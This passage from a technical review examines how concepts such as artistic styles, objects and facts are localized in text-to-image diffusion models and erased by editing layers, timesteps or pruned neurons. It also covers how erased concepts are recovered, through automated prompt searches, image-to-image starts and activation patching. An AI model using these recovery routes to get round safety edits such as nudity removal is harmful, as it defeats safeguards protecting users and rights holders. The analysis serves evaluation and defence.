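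Basu and colleagues infer from OpenJourney that the locations depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data. This is weak evidence, because fine-tuning starts from existing weights and may leave the locations unchanged. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 1.5 also have different locations for objects and facts, even though their U-Nets are similar. Basu and colleagues suggest that version 2.1's different text encoder may be the reason.

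Five people checked the results on 132 pairs of pictures, 33 from each model except DeepFloyd. Each pair showed the original picture and the one from LocoGen, and the raters scored the change from 1, for no change, to 5, for a complete one. The paper reports a success rate of 92.58 percent, but this counts every rating above 1. The full distribution is less impressive, especially for style:

| Attribute | Rated 2 or more (%) | Rated 3 or more (%) | Rated 4 or more (%) | Rated 5 (%) |
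|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.28 | 63.61 | 37.50 | 13.89 |
| Objects | 92.22 | 81.11 | 62.22 | 39.44 |
| Facts | 100.00 | 95.83 | 86.67 | 59.17 |

So the selected layers nearly always influence the style, but changing the prompt they receive usually weakens it without removing it. Either the other cross-attention layers still pass on some of the style, or the rest of the network adds it to the kind of picture the prompt describes.

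### Why the two methods disagree about cross-attention

Causal tracing gives the whole model a corrupted prompt but restores one layer's clean activations, to test whether that layer is sufficient to bring a concept back. LocoGen gives the right prompt to all but a few layers, to test whether those layers are necessary for the concept to appear, and a layer can easily be necessary without being sufficient.

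Suppose two cross-attention layers each contribute one unit of Van Gogh's style, the other 14 contribute nothing, and the style becomes visible at 1.5 units. Causal tracing restores one layer at a time, which gives only one unit, so the style does not appear and neither layer counts as causal. LocoGen changes the prompt in both layers together, which lowers the total from two units to zero. The style disappears, so LocoGen would identify these two layers as the control point.

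A later residual layer can pass the restoration test because it receives the combined result of the layers before it, but it can never appear in LocoGen's results because it doesn't receive the prompt directly. LocoGen compares cross-attention layers only with one another, so it can't show that cross-attention matters more than the rest of the U-Net.

Basu and colleagues say that causal tracing measures a layer's indirect effect, by how well the layer can repair a corrupted model, while LocoGen measures the direct effect of changing the layer's input. These labels could mislead, because in both tests the change reaches the picture through all the layers that follow.

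Neither method shows where the network stores a concept's appearance. LocoGen doesn't change any weights, so the model can still draw a Van Gogh as well as before. Layers 8 and 9 may take in words about style while weights elsewhere produce the brushstrokes. The self-attention layer in the ESD paper that added car features without the word "car" fits this explanation.

### Editing the layers that LocoGen finds

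LocoGen has to intervene every time the model runs. LocoEdit, from the same paper, makes the change permanent by rewriting the key and value matrices in the selected window. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a house in the style of a painting". For each matrix it finds the $W$ that minimises

$$\|X_{\text{orig}} W - X_{\text{target}} W^{\text{old}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W^{\text{old}}\|_2^2$$

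The rows of $X_{\text{orig}}$ are the text encoder's vectors for the last token of the concept's name, one for each prompt, and the rows of $X_{\text{target}}$ are the corresponding vectors from the replacement prompts. The two terms have the same roles as in the formula for DiffQuickFix, and the solution is

$$W = \left(X_{\text{orig}}^T X_{\text{orig}} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\left(X_{\text{orig}}^T X_{\text{target}} W^{\text{old}} + \lambda W^{\text{old}}\right)$$

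This is close to the formula for UCE. The main differences are that LocoEdit changes a few layers instead of all of them and protects other concepts with a general penalty instead of a list of concepts to preserve. Basu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01. In the single-number example used for DiffQuickFix, where the old output was 2 and the replacement's was 1, this value gives a new output of about 1.002. With numbers of that size, the penalty barely restrains the edit to the target concept.

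LocoEdit lowered the CLIP scores for styles and objects in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SDXL, and raised the scores for corrected facts. The drop for styles was largest in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney. Compared with three earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit was about as good at removing styles and slightly worse at removing objects. Basu and colleagues say it removes objects less well because it changes only some features of a trademarked character. LocoEdit updated facts better than DiffQuickFix, the only one of the three earlier methods that can update them.

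The edits did little harm to other pictures. On 320 ordinary prompts, each with a common object in one of four places, unedited Stable Diffusion had an average CLIP score of 30.04. It scored 29.99 after LocoEdit removed a style and 29.40 after LocoEdit removed an object. With DiffQuickFix, the scores were 29.61 and 29.32, respectively. An average over ordinary prompts can miss damage to closely related concepts, such as other painters, so these scores are evidence only that the model still follows prompts in general.

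LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd, even though LocoGen had identified which layers to edit. The edited model produced images unrelated to the prompt. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the T5 text encoder, which spreads information about the concept over the whole prompt, so remapping only the last token of the name misses much of it. Remapping all the tokens would probably destroy too much other information.

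### Single attention heads

Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which compare the latent with the prompt independently before the layer combines their results. A layer that controls style might do so through only some of its heads. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, examined all 128 heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose 34 categories, such as colour, material, animals and geometric patterns, and used GPT-4o to list ten example words for each. These categories are broader than the concepts that erasure methods usually target.

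They then generated 2,100 pictures and held a kind of vote at every head and each of the 50 timesteps:

1. They picked one random word for each category, for instance "white" for colour and "copper" for material.
2. The head computed keys for the 34 words and compared them with the queries from the picture in progress.
3. They averaged the resulting attention over all positions, and the category whose word received the most attention gained one point for that head.

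Each head took part in 105,000 votes. The points for one category across all 128 heads form its head relevance vector. Counting only the winning category in each vote corrects for some heads producing larger numbers than others, but it makes a head's score for "material" depend on the other 33 categories and on the words chosen to represent them.

The vote shows which words a head responds to, so Park and colleagues also tested whether those heads affect the picture. They multiplied each head's attention to the prompt's content words by −2, one head after another, starting with the most relevant. This reverses and doubles the head's contribution, although they call it weakening. In one example, an object lost its copper appearance after they had changed the 11 most relevant heads for material. When they started from the least relevant heads, the copper remained visible until they had changed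 71. CLIP scores for several categories followed the same pattern. They report that results from a random order also support the ranking.

This is a better control than most localization studies have, because the same intervention on the same number of heads gives very different results depending on the heads chosen. But the least relevant heads for one category may be important for another, so a picture that still shows copper may have changed in other ways. The intervention is also severe enough to push a picture away from a concept, which is more than removing the head's normal contribution would do.

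Park and colleagues also used the relevance vectors to strengthen a word's intended meaning. Stable Diffusion often draws the plant when a prompt uses "lavender" as a colour, so they increased the attention to this word in the heads for colour and reduced it in the heads for plants. Across ten such cases, human judges found the wrong meaning in 15.9 percent of pictures, down from 63.0 percent. The text encoder's vector for "lavender" did not change, so the choice of heads determined which meaning appeared in the picture.

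The results were less concentrated in SDXL, which has 1,300 heads. Removing a sofa required changing the 211 heads most relevant to furniture, about 16 percent of the total, compared with 9 percent for copper in the smaller model. Starting with the least relevant heads, it required changing 711. These are single examples of different concepts, so they are weak evidence on whether larger models generally spread a concept more widely.

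### Blocks in diffusion transformers

A diffusion transformer divides the latent into tokens and passes them through a series of similar blocks. It lacks the downsampling and upsampling paths that give a U-Net's layers obviously different jobs. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) searched three such models, PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57) and SANA (10), for the blocks that carry a concept. Their test set covers 1,108 artistic styles and smaller numbers of celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and types of unsafe content.

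They don't try out every window of blocks, as LocoGen does. They first measure how much each block takes from the concept's name while the model generates a picture normally. For the text token $j$ and the image token $i$, this contribution is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\|\sum_{h} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j} W^{h}_{o}\Big\|_2$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $\text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}$ is the attention that the image token pays to the text token, $v^{h}_{j}$ is the text token's value and $W^{h}_{o}$ transforms the head's output. The measure takes account of both how much attention a word gets and how much it then adds. With a single head, an attention weight of 0.5 and a transformed value of length 4 give a contribution of 2. A block that pays more attention, at 0.9, but whose transformed value has length 1 contributes only 0.9.

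Zarei and colleagues average each block's score over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, then select the highest-scoring blocks, which don't have to be adjacent. To check the selection, they give those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert". In PixArt-α this only requires changing the input to cross-attention. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers. It processes text tokens alongside the image and updates them in every block, so Zarei and colleagues run the model with both prompts and copy the neutral text tokens into the selected blocks.

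SANA takes in most concepts in a narrow group of blocks, while PixArt-α spreads them across more blocks. In FLUX, giving the selected blocks a neutral prompt removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more effectively than animals. This may be because animals share more features with other things the model has learned to draw, so it can still draw much of an animal from the neutral prompt and the remaining blocks.

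Within PixArt-α, the number of blocks that had to be changed also varied by artist. Changing the prompt in four blocks was enough to remove about 80 percent of the styles, according to an automatic measure of style similarity. Removing Picasso's style took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about 12 of the 28. Van Gogh is the standard example in research on style erasure, but his style is unusually hard to localize in this model. The location of his style may not be typical of other painters, and a method that works for an obscure painter may fail on Van Gogh.

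Zarei and colleagues also compared the six blocks their method selected in PixArt-α with the best six adjacent blocks, found by an exhaustive search of 28 windows. The best window lowered the CLIP score for style from 0.2255 to 0.2023, while their selection lowered it to 0.2061. The style measure fell from 0.8481 to 0.7669 with the best window and to 0.7781 with their selection. Their method is about 28 times faster than the search and achieves roughly 85 percent of the reduction. But it could choose any six blocks and still did worse than the best six adjacent ones, so the blocks that take most from a concept's name are not exactly the blocks that matter most for drawing it.

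### Does it help to edit the localized layers?

A localization method could be useful for erasure even if it doesn't find where a concept is stored. It would only have to identify layers where an edit works better, or does less damage, than the same edit elsewhere. Testing this requires comparing an edit to those layers with an edit to all the layers and with an edit to an equal number of randomly chosen layers.

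Basu and colleagues compared LocoEdit with updating every cross-attention layer. Updating every layer gave wrong results for some objects and facts that the localized edit handled correctly, but they reported only example pictures and no scores, so it isn't clear how often this happens. LocoGen's search compares each window of layers with all the others of the same size, but it changes the prompt, not the weights. A window that responds well to a different prompt may not be the best place to change the weights.

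Zarei and colleagues trained PixArt-α to draw something closer to a general category, such as "a painting", when the prompt named one of the 30 artists it imitates best. They trained all 28 blocks in one version and only the five that their method had selected in the other. After 200 training steps, both versions had removed the target style about equally well, but the five-block version did less damage to related styles and general image quality. It also trained 15 to 20 percent faster and used about 30 percent less memory.

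This is good evidence that training five blocks is better than training 28, but weaker evidence that the choice of blocks matters, since training fewer weights may protect the rest of the model wherever those weights are. The same explanation could apply to another of their experiments, which taught PixArt-α to draw a new subject, such as a particular dog. In that experiment, training nine selected blocks gave better results on every measure than training all of them. Only a comparison with five or nine random blocks could separate the benefit of selecting particular blocks from the benefit of training fewer.

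DiffQuickFix provides a clearer control in the text encoder, since it had hardly any effect when applied to later self-attention layers. But Fuchi and Takagi's results suggest that the choice of layer matters this much only for that kind of edit.

In experiments on PixArt-α, about 12 blocks had to receive a neutral prompt to remove Van Gogh's style, but training just five was generally enough to erase a style as thoroughly as training the whole model. The two results use different measures of style, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Training may need fewer blocks because it can make them counteract the style that the other 23 still contribute, whereas a neutral prompt only stops the selected blocks from passing it on. In that case, the edited blocks would suppress a style that the unedited ones can still help to produce.

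## When in the denoising process a concept appears

Causal tracing restores a layer of the U-Net at every timestep, so it can't show when that layer matters. The model may set a church's position in the first few steps and Van Gogh's brushwork much later. An edit that works at only some steps could then block one concept but not the other, or prevent the model from starting a concept but not from finishing one that is already partly formed.

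### How much of the latent is picture

During training, the latent at timestep $t$ is a mixture of a clean latent $z_0$ and noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Stable Diffusion scales its latents to a variance of about one, so $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the variance that comes from the picture. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\bar\alpha_t / (1-\bar\alpha_t)$. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the variance of the noise added at each of the 1,000 training timesteps rises from 0.00085 to 0.012, with its square root increasing evenly. A common 50-step sampler visits every twentieth timestep, from 981 down to 1, which gives these values:

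| Step | Timestep | Share of signal (%) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Ratio after averaging 64 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 981 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 781 | 4.3 | 0.045 | 2.9 |
| 21 | 581 | 18.0 | 0.22 | 14 |
| 26 | 481 | 30.2 | 0.43 | 28 |
| 31 | 381 | 45.5 | 0.84 | 53 |
| 41 | 181 | 78.3 | 3.6 | 230 |
| 50 | 1 | 99.8 | 586 | 37,500 |

The signal doesn't make up half of the variance until step 33, but the last column shows why large shapes can emerge well before that. The noise is independent at each position, so averaging over a block of 8 by 8 positions divides its variance by 64, while a feature that is constant over the block, such as a patch of sky, keeps its full strength. At step 11, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance is almost 3 for this feature after averaging, but only 0.045 for a detail confined to one position. The network can therefore estimate where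 the sky is long before it can estimate individual brushstrokes.

By this reasoning, layout should settle first and fine texture last. Object identity should come in between, because telling a cat from a dog depends on shapes smaller than the whole animal but larger than a patch of fur. Style doesn't fit this order. Van Gogh's brushstrokes are fine detail, but his blue and yellow palette covers large areas and could appear early.

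The table describes training latents, which contain a real picture under the noise. Generation starts from pure noise, but the network still processes it as if it contained a faint picture, and its first predictions begin to create one. Accidental patterns in the starting noise can therefore influence where objects end up.

### Predicting the layout from the first step

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, tested how early the image's layout is available inside Stable Diffusion 1.4. They recorded activations from three cross-attention blocks at the first, middle and last of 50 steps. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each block and step, which is a small network that represents activations using a few active features out of many. They labelled each feature with the objects that tended to appear where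 it was active.

They then took 5,000 new prompts and used the active features to predict which part of the picture each noun would occupy. They scored each prediction by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and actual regions divided by the total area the two regions cover together. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap.

At the first step, the features from the middle of the U-Net scored about 0.26. If the predicted and actual regions are the same size, about 41 percent of each overlaps the other. This locates the object only roughly, but at that point the model's own estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable. The score would be more informative next to that of a fixed guess, such as always placing the object in the centre, where photographers often put it.

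By the middle step, the predictions were nearly as accurate as at the end. Tinaz and colleagues found that the predicted region for a church covered the whole building at the middle step but left out the doors and windows at the last step. They suggest that more specific features represented those parts by then. The predictions at late steps may be more accurate than their scores, because the software that marked the actual regions was often less precise than the predictions.

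They could also predict the layout from activations computed with an empty prompt, though less accurately. At the first step, these activations contain no information from the text, so the starting noise must already influence the layout, which fits the explanation above.

### Changing layout and style at different stages

A feature may predict the layout without influencing it, so Tinaz and colleagues also changed the activations during generation. They divided the run into an early stage of about 20 steps, a middle stage of 20 and a final stage of 10. On the schedule above, the share of signal is about 16 percent at the end of the early stage and 78 percent at the start of the final one.

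In the layout test, they strengthened an object's features in one quarter of the picture and weakened them elsewhere. They tried ten objects in all four quarters and checked whether the object's centre landed in the intended quarter, which would happen 25 percent of the time by chance. In the style test, they added one feature at every position for 1,000 prompts. They used features for a cartoon look, paintings, and sea and sand, although the last is a setting, not a style. They counted any increase in the picture's CLIP similarity to words associated with the feature as a success.

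| Stage | Layout success (%) | Style success (%) | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Perceptual change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 69 | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35 | 93 | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23 | 78 | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The text of the paper swaps the early and final figures for style; these come from its table.)

The style percentages make early and final changes look more effective than they were, because about half the pictures would count as successes even if a change moved the similarity up or down at random. The average rise in similarity separates the stages more clearly, since it was about three times as large in the middle stage as in either of the others. Early changes altered the composition but did not produce the intended style, and final changes affected only minor textures.

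Some of the difference between stages could come from the setup, because the layout test didn't compare them at equal strength. Tinaz and colleagues set the strength to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final one. The early intervention also lasted twice as many steps as the final one. It had to be strong because information could bypass it through connections that skip the middle of the U-Net and through the prediction with an empty prompt. Middle-stage interventions already distorted the pictures at 400, so a stronger one might not have moved the objects cleanly either.

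The early style test has a different weakness. The changes may have failed partly because no early feature represented "cartoon" specifically enough. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features at the middle step, then looked for the closest matches in meaning at the first and last steps. Features were less distinct at the first step, where the average similarity between different features was 0.433, compared with 0.344 at the last step.

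One of their pictures suggests that an object's identity can change after the layout has settled. In the middle stage of denoising, they tried to move a large book to the top left. The book stayed where it was, but a teacup in the top left turned into another book. At that stage the model could apparently no longer move the main objects, but it could still turn one object into another of similar size. A concept may therefore appear in the middle of a run even if it was absent at the start.

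Tinaz and colleagues expect similar stages in diffusion transformers such as Flux, because those models also learn by removing noise at many levels. They tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Switching the prompt during a run

Switching the prompt part-way through sampling can test when a concept appears without requiring labelled features. An experimenter can start with "a cat on a sofa", change to "a dog on a sofa" after some number of steps, and check which animal appears in the final picture. Repeating this for every switching point shows when changing the prompt no longer changes the animal. The same procedure with "a photograph" and "a painting" would show whether style can be changed later in sampling than the animal can.

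A late prompt switch can fail because the latent already contains a clear cat, which the network keeps refining regardless of the prompt, or because the prompt has little effect on any late step. Running the switch in the opposite direction doesn't distinguish these explanations, but one could start the late steps from latents in which the cat is visible to different degrees and measure how much the prompt changes the prediction for each.

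Prompt switching, like the layer experiments, measures the prompt's control over the image. If the word "cat" no longer affects the image after step 20, an edit that acts on the word can skip later steps without producing more cats from ordinary prompts. But the network may draw the fur in those later steps, and it can do so without the word once a cat is visible.

### Erasure methods that choose their timesteps

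Some erasure methods concentrate on part of the denoising run. *TRCE* (2025), a method for removing harmful content, targets the early steps because the model outlines prominent regions before adding specific details. It first edits the cross-attention matrices directly, then trains the U-Net to steer early denoising away from the unwanted content, guided by a reference model's safe and unsafe predictions. For this training, *TRCE* generates 100 example runs with Stable Diffusion 1.4, or 300 when it erases several concepts, and samples training steps evenly from the first 25 of 50. Even at the end of that range, signal makes up only about 30 percent of the latent's variance.

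IRECE, a robustness add-on in *M-ErasureBench* (2026), locates the concept in the latent and intervenes at only one timestep, 781. This is step 11 of the 50-step schedule, with a signal share of 4.3 percent. Large shapes are detectable at that noise level but fine details aren't, so the choice suits a method that has to locate the concept roughly while most of the picture is still undetermined.

The same observation about outlines and details can support the opposite choice, which is to leave guidance unchanged in the early steps and reverse it from the middle onwards. In the numerical example for ESD, reversing the push changed the target from 0.5 to −0.1. Doing this only in the later steps would keep the original layout and push the details away from the concept. That may suit a painter's style, which should disappear while the houses in the picture stay in place. It is riskier for an object,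 because its outline may already be in the latent when the reversal begins.

*Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) therefore uses different training intervals for different erasure tasks. Its Key Step Table lists the steps to train for each task, with intervals chosen by experiment. Training fewer steps is meant to change the model less and so protect its other abilities. The method also varies the wording of its training prompts and uses a loss designed for classifier-free guidance.

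Miao, Fang and colleagues automate the choice in *SDErasure*. They argue that each concept depends on a narrow set of critical timesteps, which they find with a diffusion classifier. A diffusion classifier uses the denoising network to decide which of several prompts best describes a picture. It adds known noise to the picture, uses the network to predict that noise with each prompt, and chooses the prompt that gives the smallest error.

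The comparison can be made separately at each timestep. For a picture of a church, the advantage of the right word over a neutral one is

$$\text{gap}(t) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{building}}, t)\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{church}}, t)\|^2$$

Suppose the errors at one timestep are 0.13 with "building" and 0.10 with "church", and at a later, cleaner timestep they are 0.051 and 0.050. Using "church" instead of "building" reduces the error by 0.03 at the first timestep but only 0.001 at the later one, where the network can probably recognise the church from the latent itself.

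Gap size would then be a good guide to when a prompt controls the picture, but not to when the network can draw the concept. A rule that selects steps only by this gap would tend to skip steps where the network draws the concept well without its name in the prompt. Those steps could also finish drawing a church after the edit.

Once Miao and colleagues have chosen the steps, they use a loss called Score Rematching to bring the model's prediction for the unwanted concept closer to its prediction for an anchor, the concept that should replace it. The method also has a version without an anchor. Two more losses protect early generation and the concepts to be kept. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a reference set, so lower is better, and they report that the method lowered it from 9.51 to 6.74. But FID measures picture quality, and the two protective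 losses may explain some of the improvement. Testing whether the choice of steps helps would require training with the same losses on the same number of randomly chosen steps, as well as on the whole range.

An independent audit suggests that erasure with SDErasure is harder to reverse for some concepts than others. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by adding activation patterns from the original model. For each of the four objects tested, the erased concept returned in 69 to 81 percent of pictures. Of the three painters tested, Monet's style returned in none of the pictures, Kirchner's in 15 percent and Seurat's in 81 percent. Seurat's dots may be easier to bring back, or just easier for software to recognise. The recovery rates are somewhat inflated because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing layers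 and reported the more successful result for each concept.

Timing alone can't explain the difference between objects and most of these styles, and it may not contribute at all. The audit can't show which steps the edit failed to change, because it adds the patterns at every step and supplies information that the edited model may have lost.

### What an early edit leaves behind

Image-to-image generation can bypass an edit that works only in the first 25 steps. This common way to use Stable Diffusion adds noise to an existing picture and starts denoising part-way through. If someone starts from a picture of a church at step 26, the latent is already about 30 percent signal and the edited steps never run. The remaining steps can refine the church as well as they could before the edit.

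Even a run from pure noise may reach such a latent by chance. The early steps might draw a tall building with a pointed roof, which the later steps could turn into a church, especially if "church" is still in the prompt. The teacup that became a book shows that one object can turn into another in the middle of a run.

Weight edits can't be confined to a few steps as strictly as this example assumes, because the network uses the same weights at every step. Training at steps 1 to 25 can change its behaviour at step 40, usually by an unknown amount. The problem in the example is clearest for methods that intervene only while sampling, because they leave the network's behaviour at later steps unchanged.

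Edits that apply at every step can also fail to stop a model from completing a picture that has already begun. Lu and colleagues ran the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, then gave the result to an erased model. Models edited with RECE, which changes cross-attention at every step, still reproduced erased concepts in this test. On the schedule above, the share of signal is only about 1.7 percent after 5 steps and 4.3 percent after 10. The outline of a concept may be enough for the remaining layers and steps to finish it.

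*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) describes a measurement that could show at which sampling steps an edited model resists a concept. It estimates the smallest set of pushes, one $u_t$ per step, that makes the concept reappear in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with total size defined as $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \|u_t\|^2 \Delta t$. Each term in the sum measures how much pushing was used at that step. If an edit only stops a concept from starting to form, the early steps should account for most of the total, because the later ones will finish the picture without help.

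## Removing a concept by switching off neurons

Most of the edits described so far change whole matrices or blocks. If a concept depended on only a few neurons inside those layers, switching them off could remove it and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Several papers report that this works, but one of them removes about a million weights, and another removes a single "neuron" that isn't part of the original network.

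### Neurons, ablation and pruning

In a feed-forward layer, the first matrix and a non-linear function turn the incoming vector into a longer vector $h$, and the second matrix, $W$, turns $h$ back into a vector of the original length. Each number in $h$ is the activation of one neuron. In the widest feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, $h$ has 5,120 entries, and each of the layer's 1,280 outputs is a weighted sum of them. In attention layers, researchers often count each entry of a key or value vector as a neuron. In convolutional layers, a neuron is usually a channel, which is a grid of activations covering the whole latent.

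Ablating a neuron means setting its activation to zero while the model runs. The weights stay the same, so the neuron can work normally in the next run. Pruning sets weights to zero in the saved model, which makes the change permanent. Pruning all the weights that lead out of a neuron has the same effect as ablating it in every run. If only some of them are pruned, the neuron can still affect the outputs it remains connected to.

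### ConceptPrune

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, pruned individual weights in the second matrix of all 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They call these "weight neurons", although each is only one connection from a neuron to an output. To find the weights for Van Gogh, they ran prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style", then ran the same prompts without his name from the same starting noise. They scored each weight by

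$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\;\|h_j\|_2$$

where $W_{ij}$ connects neuron $j$ to output $i$, and $\|h_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of that neuron's squared activations over all prompts and positions. A weight scores highly if it is large and its neuron is very active. The method prunes a weight if its score with the concept is among the top $k$ percent for that output and is also higher than its score without the concept.

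Here is an example with four weights that lead to the same output, and with $k$ set to 50:

| Weight | Activation norm with concept | Activation norm without | Score with concept | Score without | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | pruned |
| −0.8 | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | kept |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | kept |
| 0.3 | 4 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | kept |

The weights 0.5 and −0.8 have the two highest scores with the concept, but the method keeps −0.8 because it matters more without the concept. It also keeps 0.1, which matters slightly more with the concept but scores too low to be in the top half. The method sets only 0.5 to zero, so the new row is 0, −0.8, 0.1, 0.3.

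Both scores use the same weight, so comparing them only tests whether the neuron is more active when the prompt names the concept. The top-$k$ rule then picks the outputs that the neuron strongly influences.

For styles and objects, Chavhan and colleagues set $k$ to 2, which allows about 102 weights per output in the widest layers. They repeated the selection at each of the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and pruned every weight selected at any of those steps. This removed 1 to 3 percent of the weights in these matrices, or about 0.12 percent of the model, which is roughly a million weights in a U-Net with some 860 million. They interpret the success with ten steps as evidence that styles and objects form early. But the pruned weights are missing at all 50 steps, so the result is weak evidence about when a style appears.

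For five painters, the average CLIP score between a picture and its prompt fell from 42.1 to 26.9, compared with 34.1 for ESD and 32.8 for UCE. In 94 percent of cases, the edited model's picture matched the prompt less well than the original model's. Van Gogh had the lowest rate of the five, at 84 percent, and his style was also unusually hard to remove from PixArt-α. The prompts contained the titles of paintings as well as the artist's name, so a model that had become worse at following prompts in general would also score lower. The edit did cause some general damage, lowering the score on ordinary COCO captions from 31.3 to 29.9, while UCE left it unchanged.

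Switching off the neurons may also damage the model's ability to imitate other painters, which tests on ordinary captions would miss. The method chooses neurons by comparing "a cat in Van Gogh style" with "a cat", which the model will often render as a photograph. Some of the chosen neurons may therefore respond to paintings in general.

Chavhan and colleagues also erased ten objects one at a time. A classifier recognised the erased object in 1.8 percent of pictures on average, compared with 12.5 percent for ESD and 2.7 percent for UCE. According to the paper, it recognised the other nine objects in 80.4 percent of their pictures, but the ten results listed average 82.5 percent. One of those results is 98.6 percent, while the unedited model averaged 78.2 percent in the ESD paper's version of this test. Pruning is unlikely to make other objects that much easier to recognise, so the two papers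 probably measured accuracy differently.

The test also misses some damage to similar objects. Erasing the English springer, a dog breed, also removed a few related breeds, but none of the other nine objects in the test is a dog. In another experiment, pruning neurons for "male" or "female" changed the apparent gender in 87 percent of pictures of people at work, but sometimes removed the person. In both cases, the pruned weights apparently contributed to more than the intended concept.

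ConceptPrune does hold up better than ESD and UCE when software searches for prompts that bring a concept back. The table gives the percentage of cases in which such a search succeeded:

| Concept | ESD | UCE | ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, classifier's top choice | 32 | 94 | 2 |
| Van Gogh, among its top three | 76 | 100 | 24 |
| Parachute | 54 | 43 | 34 |
| Tench (a fish) | 36 | 22 | 10.4 |
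| Garbage truck | 24 | 38 | 0 |
| Church | 60 | 68 | 22.2 |

Much of ConceptPrune's advantage over UCE probably comes from disabling connections that every prompt has to use, whereas a different prompt can get around UCE's edit. But after pruning, the model could still draw parachutes in a third of cases and churches in more than a fifth, so other weights must also help produce these objects.

### Neurons in keys and values

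Basu and colleagues looked for neurons inside the few cross-attention layers that LocoGen had selected for style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They computed key and value vectors for prompts with and without an artist's name. For each of the 1,280 entries, they calculated a z-score, the difference between the two groups of prompts relative to its variation. They ablated the 30, 50 or 100 entries with the largest z-scores while the model generated pictures.

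Ablating the neurons weakened the styles of six artists. Ablating more neurons weakened the styles further but also reduced image quality, which Basu and colleagues think happens because the neurons also carry information about other visual attributes. Even the smallest set is 2.3 percent of the entries, and the largest is 7.8 percent.

The prompts used to select the neurons were essentially the same as those used to measure the effect, with only eight to eleven per artist for most artists, so the results may be worse on new prompts. In any case, ablating entries of the keys and values changes the information the denoising network receives from the name "Monet", but doesn't change the weights that generate his water lilies.

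### Choosing weights by training

Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, began by asking what happens to individual neurons after an ESD edit. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and treated each channel in 22 convolutional layers as a neuron. They measured how strongly a channel is linked with a concept by

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|z^{*}\|_1 - \|\tilde z\|_1\,\big]$$

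where $z^{*}$ holds the channel's activations in the original model and $\tilde z$ its activations in the erased one. The five channels that ESD had quieted most in each layer counted as concept neurons. When a search found a prompt that brought the concept back, these channels changed more than the others and became active again.

This fits the view that ESD suppresses a concept without removing it. It is weaker evidence that these channels produce the concept, because they were chosen for being active when the original model generates it. If a church reappears in the image, channels that respond to churches should become active again whether or not they helped produce it.

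When Yang and colleagues ablated the top channel in each layer of a model that ESD had already edited to remove nudity, the FID on COCO captions rose from 14.32 to 17.31. They suspect that the channels also serve other concepts. They therefore pruned individual weights and let training decide which ones:

$$\min_{M\in\{0,1\}^p}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta^{*}\odot M}(x_t,c,t) - y\big\|_2^2$$

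Here $\theta^{*}$ holds the $p$ original weights, and the mask $M$ multiplies each of them by 1 or 0. The target $y$ is the same as in ESD. Training can't adjust zeros and ones gradually, so the mask takes values between 0 and 1 during training, and a threshold of 0.5 then determines which weights to drop.

The masks pruned about 0.001 percent of the weights, on the order of 10,000. The nudity mask gave an FID of 13.60, slightly better than ESD's 14.32, so choosing weights this way did much less damage than removing whole channels.

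ESD's target lies beyond the prediction for a blank prompt, in the direction away from Van Gogh. Training may well have found weights whose removal makes the rest of the network steer images away from his style, wherever that style is stored. The result therefore doesn't show that the 10,000 weights contain the concept.

The edit removed Van Gogh's style for all 50 test prompts, while ESD removed it for 84 percent. Two automated searches brought the style back in only 10 and 14 percent of cases. The edit worked less well on objects. It removed churches from 88 percent of the pictures, and the searches brought them back in 36 and 32 percent of cases. UCE did about as well on objects overall.

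Training also removed different types of weights for different concepts. For the tench, most of the pruned weights were in attention layers and the feed-forward layers next to them. For Van Gogh, most were in the value matrices of cross-attention. The Van Gogh result fits the idea that values determine what a word contributes, but the mask for style could only prune cross-attention layers, so it doesn't show that values matter more than feed-forward or residual layers.

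### When a single neuron is enough

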